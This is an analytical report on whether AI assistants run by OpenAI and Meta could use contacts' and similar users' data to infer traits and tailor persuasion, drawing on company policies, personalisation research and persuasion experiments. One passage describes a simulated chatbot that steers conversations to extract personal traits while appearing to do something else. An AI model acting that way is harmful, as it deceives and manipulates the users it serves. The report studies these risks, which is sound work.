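An operator can use these methods only if it holds data about other people and can connect those people to the user. OpenAI and Meta have published a good deal about the data behind their assistants. What a company says it does, or what outsiders have seen it do, may differ from what its policy permits and from what its data would make technically possible. For example, OpenAI says it stores codes for the phone numbers in users' address books. Those codes could help it guess a user's politics from the user's contacts, but storing them doesn't establish that OpenAI makes such guesses or that its policy permits them.

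### Contact importing at OpenAI

An OpenAI (2026) help page for people who don't use its services describes what happens to their phone number if a user chooses to import a contact list that includes it. OpenAI hashes each number in the list, which converts it into a code, and checks whether the code matches an existing account. It stores the codes on its servers, linked to the user who uploaded them, and keeps checking for matches in case the owner of a number signs up later. OpenAI says it deletes the contact list after matching and doesn't receive names or e-mail addresses.

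The stated purpose is to help users find people they know. If a number matches an account, the uploader may see a suggestion to follow it, and anyone they follow may get a notification and an option to follow back. OpenAI (2026) gives group chats as an example of a service where this is useful, on a companion page for users.

OpenAI can still tell who has whose number after hashing, because the same number must produce the same code each time for matching to work. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all import their contacts, and all three have the number of Dev, who has never had an account. OpenAI then holds the same code for all three users. The code doesn't reveal Dev's name, but if Dev signs up with that number, OpenAI can tell which users already had it, even before Dev sends a first message. Information from contacts would be most useful at this stage, known as the cold start.

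Someone may also be able to turn a code back into a number. A ten-digit number has at most ten billion possible values, and a computer can hash them all and look for a match. A secret key would stop an outsider from doing this, but not a company that has the key.

The lack of names limits what OpenAI can learn, because address books often label people as "Mum" or add the name of a clinic, and a phone number alone doesn't reveal those details. But when a number matches an account, OpenAI may also hold that person's conversations. It could therefore have enough information to guess a new user's politics, as in the opening example.

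OpenAI's policies restrict the use of contact data more than its technology does. A table in the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists the kinds of data used for each purpose. It lists "Contact Data" only for identifying a user's contacts and telling the user if they join later, not for personalising the service, personalising ads or improving the models. The June version did not list advertising as a purpose, and OpenAI did not extend the use of contact data when it added advertising.

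However, the table lists "Usage Data" for personalising both the service and ads, and OpenAI defines this to include "the people with whom you interact". OpenAI also treats messages to other users as content, which it can use for the same purposes. So the policy may let OpenAI use data about a friend the user messages more freely than data about someone whose number is only in the user's address book. OpenAI doesn't specify whether following someone counts as interacting with them.

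The rules for Americans are less clear. The main text of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in its May 2026 version, gives the same purpose for contact data. But a table required by some state laws lists contact data with almost everything else OpenAI collects, beside a single list of purposes that includes personalisation and ads. This grouping may only be meant to keep the table short, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI uses address books to choose ads. But it doesn't rule that out as clearly as the European table does.

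OpenAI also says in the American policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer people's characteristics. This may not cover the inference in the opening example, because a hashed phone number might not count as sensitive data, even if an operator could use it to guess something sensitive.

People without accounts have little say in this. OpenAI says it processes their numbers on the basis of its own and its users' "legitimate interests", not their consent. It also says their ability to exercise their data rights may be limited because importing "only takes place for a matter of seconds", although the stored codes are kept for longer.

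### How ChatGPT chooses ads

Ads appear below answers for adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system converts the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content) and uses both to search for ads that might match. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads.

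According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, which ad ChatGPT shows depends on the current conversation, the text of the ad and the page it links to, and the advertiser's hints and targeting choices. General location and language can also affect the choice. If several ads are eligible, relevance and the advertisers' bids help decide which comes first. If the user has personalisation on, the system can also draw on past chats, memory, and which ads the user has hidden or engaged with. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* says this lets ads reflect a user's "broader interests and preferences". Turning personalisation off limits the system to the current chat and basic context.

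These signals all come from the user's own activity and don't include contacts. But OpenAI also says it selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes", and predicting whether someone will click or buy normally requires data on how earlier users responded. Other people's behaviour therefore probably affects which ads a user sees, even if the user's friends have no special influence.

Advertisers can also send OpenAI such data. OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* cover the data they send about what people do after seeing an ad, such as making a purchase. OpenAI may use these data to improve how it delivers ads and to create custom audiences, which are lists of people an advertiser wants to reach or avoid.

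A more direct way to use similar users would be a lookalike audience, in which the platform finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self serve expands* reported no sign of this feature when OpenAI introduced custom audiences. It cited a LinkedIn post that said Facebook had added lookalikes soon after introducing its own custom audiences. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* still describes only ways to include people on a list, exclude them, or change the bid for them, up to ten times the normal amount.

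The closest thing to tailored persuasion in OpenAI's documents is a tool for writing ads. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published in November, say the company may offer AI tools that adapt an advertiser's material, including by "dynamically tailoring them to the context of a user's interaction with OpenAI". Two people who asked different questions could then see different arguments for the same product. The terms permit this but don't show how often it happens, and they don't mention tailoring to traits inferred from other users.

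OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers can't alter the model's responses, and that by default ChatGPT can't see the ads shown alongside its answers. If this is accurate, an advertiser can't pay for a slanted answer. But the conversation still determines which ads appear, and an answer can still draw on what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

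Several rules restrict political persuasion:

- OpenAI doesn't accept political ads or show other ads near conversations about politics.
- Advertisers may not upload data about people's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other sensitive traits, according to OpenAI.
- Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, nobody may use its services to decide which voter should receive which campaign message, or to write campaign messages for particular groups of voters to be sent out, even if a person checks them first.

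The last two rules bind advertisers and users, not OpenAI. The ban on political ads could change, since OpenAI's *Ad policies* describe the categories it restricts "at launch" and say the list may evolve. By contrast, OpenAI has promised that the independence of answers "will always remain true". None of these rules prevents an ordinary company from using ads to influence what people buy.

### What Meta knows about friends

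Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, so it can find out who a user's friends are without an address book. Zhang and colleagues showed in a study of Facebook comments that such links can help predict who will click on an ad. Meta could use the same kind of data to work out what a user of its assistant, Meta AI, might respond to.

Meta's announced personalization is more modest. *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant*, which Meta published in early 2025, gives the example of a user in the United States or Canada who asks for something fun to do with the family. Meta AI might suggest a country music show based on the home location in the user's Facebook profile, the videos of country artists the user has watched, and its memory that the user has a partner and two young children. This suggestion doesn't require data about what the user's friends like.

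Even so, other people's behaviour may have contributed to the suggestion. Facebook's recommender chose many of the videos the user saw, and recommenders commonly rely on data about similar users. If the assistant treats the viewing history as evidence of taste, it is partly relying on the recommender's earlier predictions of what the user would like.

In December 2025, Meta also began passing data from its assistant to the rest of its services. Naidu (2025) summarised the change in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Facebook's revised privacy policy lets Meta use people's questions and requests to its AI, and the AI's answers, to personalise content, features and ads. Unlike OpenAI, Meta can therefore use conversations with its assistant to shape a person's social media feed.

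The same policy covers information that others give the AI about a user. Suppose Sam has never mentioned religion online, but a friend asks Meta AI for help politely declining an invitation to a fundraiser at Sam's church. The friend has now given Meta information about Sam that is more direct than a guess from homophily, since Meta would only have to work out which Sam the friend meant. Naidu reports that Facebook will record such information, which can include messages and content that the user had shared with the friend. But that doesn't establish that Meta links the information to Sam's account, or that Meta AI uses it when it answers Sam.

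Meta announced in June 2026 that it would again expand the data available to its assistant. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026), data from outside businesses, such as people's purchases and the games they had played on other websites, would help personalise Facebook's feed and Meta AI's responses. Meta already used these data for ads. The change was due to begin in July in the United States and several other countries.

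This shortens the assistant's cold start, the period when it knows little about a new user. A person who has never told Meta AI anything may have bought running shoes from a shop that shares its data with Meta, and Meta may know a lot about other people who bought the same shoes. Users can stop Meta from using this information for personalisation. But eWeek notes that Meta is removing another control, which let people disconnect the information from their accounts, and Meta has not said that the remaining setting will disconnect it.

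Assistants that act on a user's behalf can reach more data about other people. eWeek reports that features Meta introduced in July 2026 can connect to e-mail and calendar apps. An inbox contains messages other people wrote, and a calendar shows whom the user meets. An assistant needs some of this data to arrange a meeting, but the same access could help it infer traits.

Other operators may have comparable data. Google makes the assistant Gemini and runs Gmail, and xAI, which makes Grok, is part of the same company as the social network X. Both companies could link an assistant to records of who knows whom, but owning both services is not evidence that they use such records to infer users' traits.

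### Is there evidence of persuasion based on contacts?

The table sets out the position for the main practices. Most of the entries in the second column rest on the companies' own descriptions.

| Practice | Documented | Permitted or not ruled out | Only technically possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contact importing | Storing coded phone numbers and suggesting accounts to follow | Personalisation based on the people a user interacts with | Guessing a user's politics from contacts' conversations |
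| Ads in ChatGPT | Matching ads to the current chat and, with personalisation on, to past chats and memory | Rewriting an ad to fit the conversation | Choosing an argument based on what persuaded the user's friends |
| Meta AI's use of social media data | Using the user's own profile and viewing history | Recording what others tell the AI about a user | Fitting an answer to the views of the user's friends |
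| Meta AI's use of data from businesses | Announced plans to use purchases and games to personalise responses | Using such data in Facebook's feed as well as in ads | Inferring political views from people with similar purchases |

None of these documents describes an assistant inferring a user's traits from named contacts to persuade the user. An outside test of ChatGPT's ads didn't find this either. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, reports that 404 Media bought two ads warning users that people hired by OpenAI read some chats. 404 Media asked OpenAI to show the ads to people discussing privacy, AI or current technology, and examined the options for uploading lists of people. The test could show what an advertiser can request, but not what OpenAI infers about each user.

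The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because outsiders would find this kind of persuasion hard to detect. Users can't compare the answer they receive with the one they would have received if they had different friends. Even when an answer clearly fits a user's politics, the assistant might have inferred those politics from the user's contacts or from the user mentioning a candidate three weeks earlier.

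Advertisers can't see much more, and OpenAI told Southern that it has no plans to report which prompts led to an ad. OpenAI also forbids advertisers to use its ad-writing tools to reveal or imply access to private information about a user. This protects people's privacy, but it also means a tailored ad should contain no obvious sign of what information the system has about the user. Naidu found that Meta's revised policy for Facebook no longer details what information determines which ads people see.

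Researchers can study who sees which ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) does this for ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. But if supporters of one party see an ad more often, the cause could be data about their friends, their own chats or where they live.

To isolate the effect of contacts on an assistant's replies, researchers would need two sets of accounts with the same history but different contacts, and those contacts would need accounts that reveal their politics. The researchers would also need many replies, because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. If tailoring raised the share of replies favouring one side of an issue from 50% to 55%, they would need nearly 1,600 independent replies from each set for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The operator could check much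 more easily by looking at which data its system retrieved before writing a reply.

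## What do other users' data add to an assistant's picture of a user?

OpenAI and Meta don't publish enough for outsiders to tell how much better an assistant would know a user if it also used data about other people. Academic studies of personalisation give some idea, usually by comparing an assistant that uses only the person's own history with one that also uses other users' data.

An ordinary personalised assistant stores a user's past messages, or notes on them. When the user makes a request, it searches the store for relevant items and adds them to the text the language model reads before answering. Someone who once mentioned being vegetarian then gets vegetarian suggestions for dinner. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls such stored facts memory and distinguishes them from inference, which goes beyond what the user has said. If someone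 asks for help with an e-mail requesting sick leave, for example, a model may infer something about their health, role at work and relationship with their manager.

A new user has no history to search, so the assistant can only give generic answers. An established user's history can also have gaps. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose history shows a clear liking for science fiction but not how they write when they are critical. A model imitating this user's reviews would have to write generically or make up a tone.

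### Borrowing from similar users

The simplest remedy is to search other users' histories too. The system turns each user's history into a vector, much as matrix factorisation does with ratings, and finds the users whose vectors are closest to the target user's. It can then add to the prompt either extracts from their histories or a description of how the target user differs from them. But two people can be similar overall and still differ on the point that matters. For example, someone who reads the same novels as the target user may write far harsher reviews.

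CoPersona tries to avoid this by comparing users on one aspect of their behaviour, or facet, at a time:

1. It groups users with similar histories, and a language model proposes a few facets that distinguish the groups. For book reviews these were engagement, preferred genres, critical tone, length and diversity of themes.
2. A language model summarises each user on each facet from up to six reviews, and labels the evidence as none, weak, moderate or strong.
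3. For each facet, the system links the user to up to five others with similar summaries, giving less weight to links that rest on weak evidence.
4. When it writes for the user, the system adds the similar users' summaries to the prompt. It also gives the model a learned vector that combines the user's own data with theirs.

For each facet, the vector starts from a weighted average:

γ × (the user's own vector) + (1 − γ) × (the average of similar users' vectors)

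The weight γ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the evidence. If the user has revealed almost nothing about their tone, the system relies mostly on the tone of people who resemble them in other ways.

The researchers tested this on Amazon reviews. The model received a product and the user's rating, and had to predict the user's review. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words the predicted and actual reviews share on a scale from 0 to 1. All the methods used the same small language model.

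| Method | Uses other users' data | Books | Films and TV | CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | No | 0.291 | 0.247 | 0.260 |
| Retrieval from the user's own history | No | 0.315 | 0.269 | 0.280 |
| Retrieval plus a summary of that history | No | 0.314 | 0.276 | 0.288 |
| Description of how the user differs from similar users (DPL) | Yes | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.295 |
| Learned vectors for differences between users (DEP) | Yes | 0.362 | 0.306 | 0.314 |
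| CoPersona | Yes | 0.395 | 0.314 | 0.322 |

Describing how the user differs from others added very little to the user's own history. With a larger language model, it did no better than plain retrieval on this measure for books (0.339 compared with 0.340), although it did better on two of the other three measures. CoPersona's lead is bigger, but CoPersona also fine-tunes the language model and DEP does not, so part of the gap may come from the extra training.

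Removing parts of the system better isolates what other users' data adds. On books, CoPersona's score fell from 0.395 to 0.382 without the similar users' summaries in the prompt, and to 0.367 without the learned vector, so other users' data did help. But the score rose to 0.406 when the system retrieved the user's most recent reviews instead of those that best matched the product. This gain of 0.011 from choosing different reviews from the user's own history was almost as large as the 0.013 gain from the similar users' summaries.

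Borrowing from other users should help most when users have written little, and the researchers prepared three more product categories to test this. CoPersona clearly beat DEP on video games (0.293 to 0.266) and sports equipment (0.300 to 0.284). On musical instruments, it only tied with retrieval from the user's own history, and it scored lower than the model with no personalisation (0.176 to 0.206) on METEOR, a measure that also gives credit for synonyms.

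These scores measure how well a system imitates someone's reviews, not whether it has correctly identified any of the reviewer's traits or whether the user would like its answers.

### Learning from earlier users' choices

Another approach is to learn which answers people prefer. A reward model scores each possible answer by how much a user would like it, and the scores can differ between users. Since a new user has expressed no preferences, the system starts from patterns it found among earlier users.

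Suppose that 60% of a tutoring assistant's earlier students mostly wanted worked examples and chose them over proofs 80% of the time. The other 40% mostly wanted proofs and chose worked examples only 20% of the time. If a new student chooses a worked example once, the probability that they belong to the first group is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

If the first group also tended to prefer short answers, the assistant could shorten its answers before the student had shown any preference about length.

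Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested a more elaborate version called CODuel. Each student asks 24 questions. For each one, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or guiding questions, and the student chooses between the two answers. The system describes a student by a list of numbers θ, which state how much the student likes each style and how closely their choices follow a separate model's rating of which styles suit the question. The probability that the student prefers answer A to answer B is

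1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

where each score comes from θ and the question. CODuel groups earlier students with similar θ, uses these groups as its first guess about a new student, and updates the guess after every choice.

A language model simulated each student from a written description and chose between the answers. One test used eight new descriptions, and two others each used 350 different students, whose descriptions combined traits such as a preferred tone or length. In the table, 0 means doing no better than showing two styles at random, and 100 means always showing the two answers the student would like best.

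| Method | Eight new descriptions | 350 students with combined traits | The same, with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Starting from the average earlier student (HierTS) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel without data from other students | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed formula for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

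Data from other students raised CODuel's score by 17 or 18 points in every test. The benefit grew as data accumulated. Compared with using no data from others, the remaining shortfall was 14% to 16% smaller for the first quarter of students and 27% to 31% smaller for the last quarter.

Other users' data can also make the results worse. On the eight new descriptions, starting from the average earlier student gave a lower score than learning from each student's data alone. If half the students want proofs and half want analogies, the average may not resemble any student. CODuel guards against this by using its groups only while they predict a student's choices better than the student's own data do. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the shortfall without this safeguard was 13% larger than when learning from each user's data alone. With the safeguard, there was no detectable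 harm.

The size of the benefit for real people is less clear. Two of the researchers judged 204 pairs of answers, and the language model agreed with each of them (74% and 73% of the time) at least as often as they agreed with each other (70%). This suggests that the model followed the descriptions reasonably well, but it doesn't show that real students' preferences follow similar patterns. Students built from a short list of traits may have more in common than real students do.

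### How quickly the user's own data take over

CoPersona and CODuel both rely less on other people as evidence about the user accumulates. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an uncertain estimate about one person towards the average for similar people. The standard formula is

estimate = n/(n + k) × (the user's own average) + k/(n + k) × (similar users' average)

Here n is the number of informative messages from the user, and the constant k is the variance of the noise in a single message divided by the variance between similar users. A large k means that individual messages are unreliable or that similar users are nearly identical, so other people's data are the better guide to the user's traits.

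Suppose an assistant is estimating how much detail a user likes, on a scale from 0 to 10. Similar users average 8, while this user's own messages suggest 3. The table uses k = 5 as an illustration, but the right value would depend on the trait and the system.

| Informative messages | Weight on the user's own data | Weight on others' data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 17% | 83% | 7.2 |
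| 5 | 50% | 50% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 45 | 90% | 10% | 3.5 |

At first, an assistant's estimate of how much detail a user likes comes entirely from other people's data. That share falls to half after the user sends five messages that reveal the preference, and to a tenth after 45. An active user might send 45 messages in a week, if every message revealed the preference.

Many traits come up much less often. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected more than 1.2 million messages from people who had donated their full ChatGPT histories. A language model classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information, but only 1.5% of those, or about one in 190 of all messages, fell into the category of political views. At that rate, a user who had sent 1,000 messages would have revealed something about their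 politics in about five of them, and with k = 5, other people's data would still supply half of the estimate. Sexual orientation came up in about one message in 2,600.

These averages oversimplify the calculation. How often people discuss politics varies from constantly to never. A single message such as "I'm canvassing for the Greens on Saturday" can also be enough to reveal a user's politics, but the formula treats all informative messages as equally revealing. Messages about other subjects may also contain indirect clues.

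There is some evidence that borrowing from other users adds little once a user has provided any data. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) tests a system that learns reusable patterns from many users and then selects among them for a new user. With only one record from the new user, its accuracy on a classification benchmark was 80.6%, compared with 79.3% for a method that trains a separate module for each user. With the user's full history, the shared system's score on a measure that weights rare and common categories equally still rose from 0.560 to 0.621.

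### What the user's own words reveal

The formula treats a user's messages as direct measurements of a trait, but language models can also infer traits that the user never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed this with comments from 520 public Reddit profiles. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. Across eight attributes, including location, income and sex, the best accuracy was about 85%.

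That figure applies only to traits that a careful human reader could find, because the researchers labelled the profiles by reading them. They produced 1,184 labels out of a possible 4,160, and the test did not cover the traits of people who gave no clues. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that steered conversations towards revealing answers while appearing to do something else. An operator that did this could increase the number of informative messages without waiting for a subject to come up.

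Zaman and Garimella asked people about their traits directly, so their study is a better guide to ordinary use of an assistant. Their main test covered 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, to infer three traits from the rest. The accuracies below are calculated from their results for each group.

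| Trait | Guessing the commonest value | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | about 81% |
| Gender | 66% | about 76% |
| Age group (four options) | 40% | about 52% |

When the model settled on the right country or gender, it had typically done so within the first 5% of a person's text history, the smallest amount tested. For age, it typically needed 70%.

Its errors followed stereotypes. It often took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and correctly identified only half of the women. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It didn't identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being that old. A newer model might do better, so an operator may be able to infer more than these results suggest.

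Even this kind of inference depends on other people. A language model can connect hook turns with Melbourne only because other people have written about them. Monteiro and colleagues similarly define inference as combining what the user said with outside knowledge and patterns in the population. Inferences differ in whether the operator also needs records of its other users or can rely on the model's general knowledge.

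Llama's general knowledge predicted country and gender better than a model trained on examples. Zaman and Garimella also tested XGBoost, a standard method that learns from people whose traits are known. On a score that combines precision and recall, Llama beat XGBoost by 0.86 to 0.52 for country and 0.76 to 0.64 for gender, but by only 0.51 to 0.48 for age. XGBoost was trained on about a thousand users, and an operator with millions could train a much stronger model. The operator could also correct some of Llama's mistakes, for instance by learning from its Nigerian users that fluent English doesn't make someone American.

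Personality is harder to infer than country. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three language models assess people's personalities from 555 recorded interviews, compared the results with the participants' questionnaire answers, and concluded that the models' abilities were still limited. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an earlier model trained on more than 3 million job interview transcripts, whose predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with actual scores. For openness the correlation was 0.45, almost the same as the 0.43 that Kosinski and colleagues obtained from Facebook likes. The questionnaires differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that interviews reveal much more about people's openness than their likes do.

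An assistant can also infer too much from a conversation. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people check the traits that a language model had extracted from real users' conversations. The share of doubtful or wrong traits was 22 percentage points higher for these conversations than for the artificial ones researchers often use. The most common problem was generalising from too little evidence, such as inferring that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. The model also recorded the contents of tasks as facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter.

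Even accurate traits didn't reliably improve the answers. When Zhang, Liu and August gave five language models only traits that human judges considered relevant, the judges rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than generic ones. The judges weren't the users, who might have valued different things. But if relevant traits improve an assistant's answers so little, a slightly better estimate of those traits from other people's data may not make a noticeable difference.

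### When other people's data still matter

Other people's data are most useful before a user sends the first message. At this stage, friends are more useful than similar users, because the operator has no behaviour to match and so can't look for similar users yet. Without a contact list, it has only the average for all its users or for those in the same country.

This advantage may not last long. One informative message is enough to start looking for similar users, and the user's own data may also be available from elsewhere. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to download their records from several companies. An AI agent then tried to pick out what each person would buy on Amazon from a list that included 40 other products. When the agent had only the person's Amazon history, its top five choices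 included at least one real purchase in 86.6% of cases. Adding the person's Google and YouTube history raised this to 90.0%.

This small study did not test data from other people, but it suggests that the user's own records could be an alternative. A user who connects an e-mail account or uploads a shopping history gives the assistant a detailed record on the first day. Wang and colleagues argue that companies have relied on patterns across their users partly because each company sees only a fragment of any one person's life. An assistant with access to more of that life would need those patterns less.

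Other people's data is probably more useful when a user never mentions a subject. Zaman and Garimella tried to infer which of three political options each of 212 Indian users had supported in the 2024 general election. Using ChatGPT histories, they scored 0.52 out of 1, lower than for any other trait they tried to infer from those histories, but higher than with the same people's Google searches (0.46) or YouTube viewing (0.29). So even a full history can leave a lot of uncertainty about someone's politics, and data about friends or similar users could reduce it.

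It isn't clear how much other users' data add to an assistant's picture of a user. If people who ask about allotments and folk music tend to support one party, a language model may already have learned this link in training. Records of similar users help only if they reveal links the model missed or correct ones it got wrong. A proper test would infer the same hidden trait for the same people twice, once from their conversations alone and once with other users' data added. CoPersona and CODuel come close to this design, but they measure writing style and preferred answers, not hidden traits.

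Concealment is harder to handle, because the shrinkage formula assumes that a user's messages are noisy but honest. If someone deliberately gives a false impression of their politics, each new message makes the estimate more certain but no more accurate. Data from similar users doesn't solve this problem, because the system chooses those users based on the same misleading messages. It will match someone who talks like a supporter of one party with that party's real supporters.

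Friends' data are the most promising source for inferring traits that a user conceals, because the user doesn't control what friends disclose. But the accuracy of these inferences is largely unknown, because the studies of attribute inference hardly tested people who were hiding a trait.

### Research that used real social ties

Nearly all research on personalising language models uses data from similar users. The data sets, such as Amazon reviews, rarely record who knows whom. *Decoding the Silent Majority* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It used follower links on Twitter to predict whether a user would respond positively, negatively or neutrally to a news headline, and how strongly.

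The researchers were particularly interested in lurkers, who read a lot but post little and so resemble an assistant's new users. They first used ChatGPT to infer each user's values, such as loyalty or tradition, from their profile and past posts. They then built a network of 18,634 accounts with links showing who followed whom, who had responded to which headline, and who held which value. A graph neural network passed information along these links to make its predictions. For lurkers, its accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher than the baseline model's.

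Not all of this gain comes from friends. The links through shared values and headlines connect people who may never have interacted, and Sun and colleagues single out these two kinds of link as vital to the results. They also found that more than 44.6% of users shared values with people at least two steps away in the network. Many of the accounts that people followed were also among the 10,000 most followed in the data. People can follow a celebrity or a newspaper without any friendship, and doing so reveals their interests much as liking a page does.

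*Synthia* (2025) describes personas that a language model wrote from people's social media posts. Two people's personas were more similar if one followed the other than if neither did. However, simpler methods of summarising the posts could not reliably distinguish linked people from people who only belonged to the same community. Friends' data may therefore add little once an assistant knows a user's community, as with colleagues from one workplace.

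Unlike follower links, a contact list can include relatives, colleagues and old school friends whom the user would never follow in public. In the Twitter predictability study, adding contacts' posts raised the limit on how accurately the user's next word could be predicted, which suggests that such people's words may add some information even when the user has already written a lot. None of these studies gave an assistant a user's real contacts and measured whether it then inferred the user's traits or preferences more accurately than from the conversation alone.

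## Does tailoring to known traits persuade more?

Researchers can test whether a tailored message persuades more than a good general one without inferring anyone's traits. They can ask people about themselves in a survey, give the answers to a language model, and measure whether its arguments become more persuasive. This is the best case for tailoring, because the model has true information. If knowing a person's party makes an argument only slightly more persuasive, guessing it from their contacts is unlikely to help more.

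### Choosing the comparison

The result depends heavily on what the researchers compare the tailored message with. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) randomly divided 8,587 American adults into four groups. The control group read nothing. Everyone else read a message of about 200 words in which GPT-4 argued for one of four policy positions. One group got a general message, another got one tailored to between one and nine true facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, and the third got one tailored to false facts. The table shows how much higher support for the position was in each of these groups than in the control group, in percentage points.

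| Policy position | General message | Tailored to true facts | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The tailored message raised support by 4.83 points compared with reading nothing, but any decent argument might do that. It did 1.71 points better than a message tailored to the wrong person, but some of that gap may exist because a bad fit makes a message less persuasive. Only the comparison with the general message measures what the personal data added, and there the tailored message did 1.37 points worse. That difference was not statistically significant on average, though the general message was significantly better on China and NATO.

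The general message also has to be as good as the model can make it without the data. Otherwise, the comparison would partly measure the quality of the writing rather than the effect of tailoring. In this experiment, the same model wrote both kinds of message at the same length, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible.

Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't help either. Each additional fact changed the effect by 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero, and none of the ten kinds of fact worked better than the others. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may be about the policy itself rather than the reader. GPT-4's portrayal of what different groups believe may also have been inaccurate or stereotyped.

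*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on schools. General messages, tailored messages and two kinds of conversation all moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages were not clearly better than general ones. When a model summarised each text's main argument in a sentence, the summaries overlapped strongly between conditions even though the full texts differed. Tailoring therefore seems to have changed the presentation more than the argument.

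### What the 81.2% figure measures

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

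The reference group debated a human who had no personal data about them. The table shows how each other group's odds of ending up at a higher level of agreement with the opponent's side differed from the reference group's. The last column converts the odds into probabilities, assuming the reference group had a 50% chance.

| Opponent | Difference in odds | 95% interval | Equivalent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
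| Human without personal data | reference | | 50% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |

The 81.2% increase therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives the effect of the data alone, a 48.7% increase in the odds.

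The original paper reported that this increase was statistically significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, published in September, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation. The comparison with humans still holds, but the experiment doesn't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

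The 81.2% figure is easy to misread. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, treated it as the effect of personalisation when calculating how many participants their own experiment needed.

### The largest experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of personal data much more precisely. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

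They tested three ways of using personal data:

1. **Prompting.** The model received the person's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI.
3. **Reward modelling.** A second model used the same information to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the system sent that reply.

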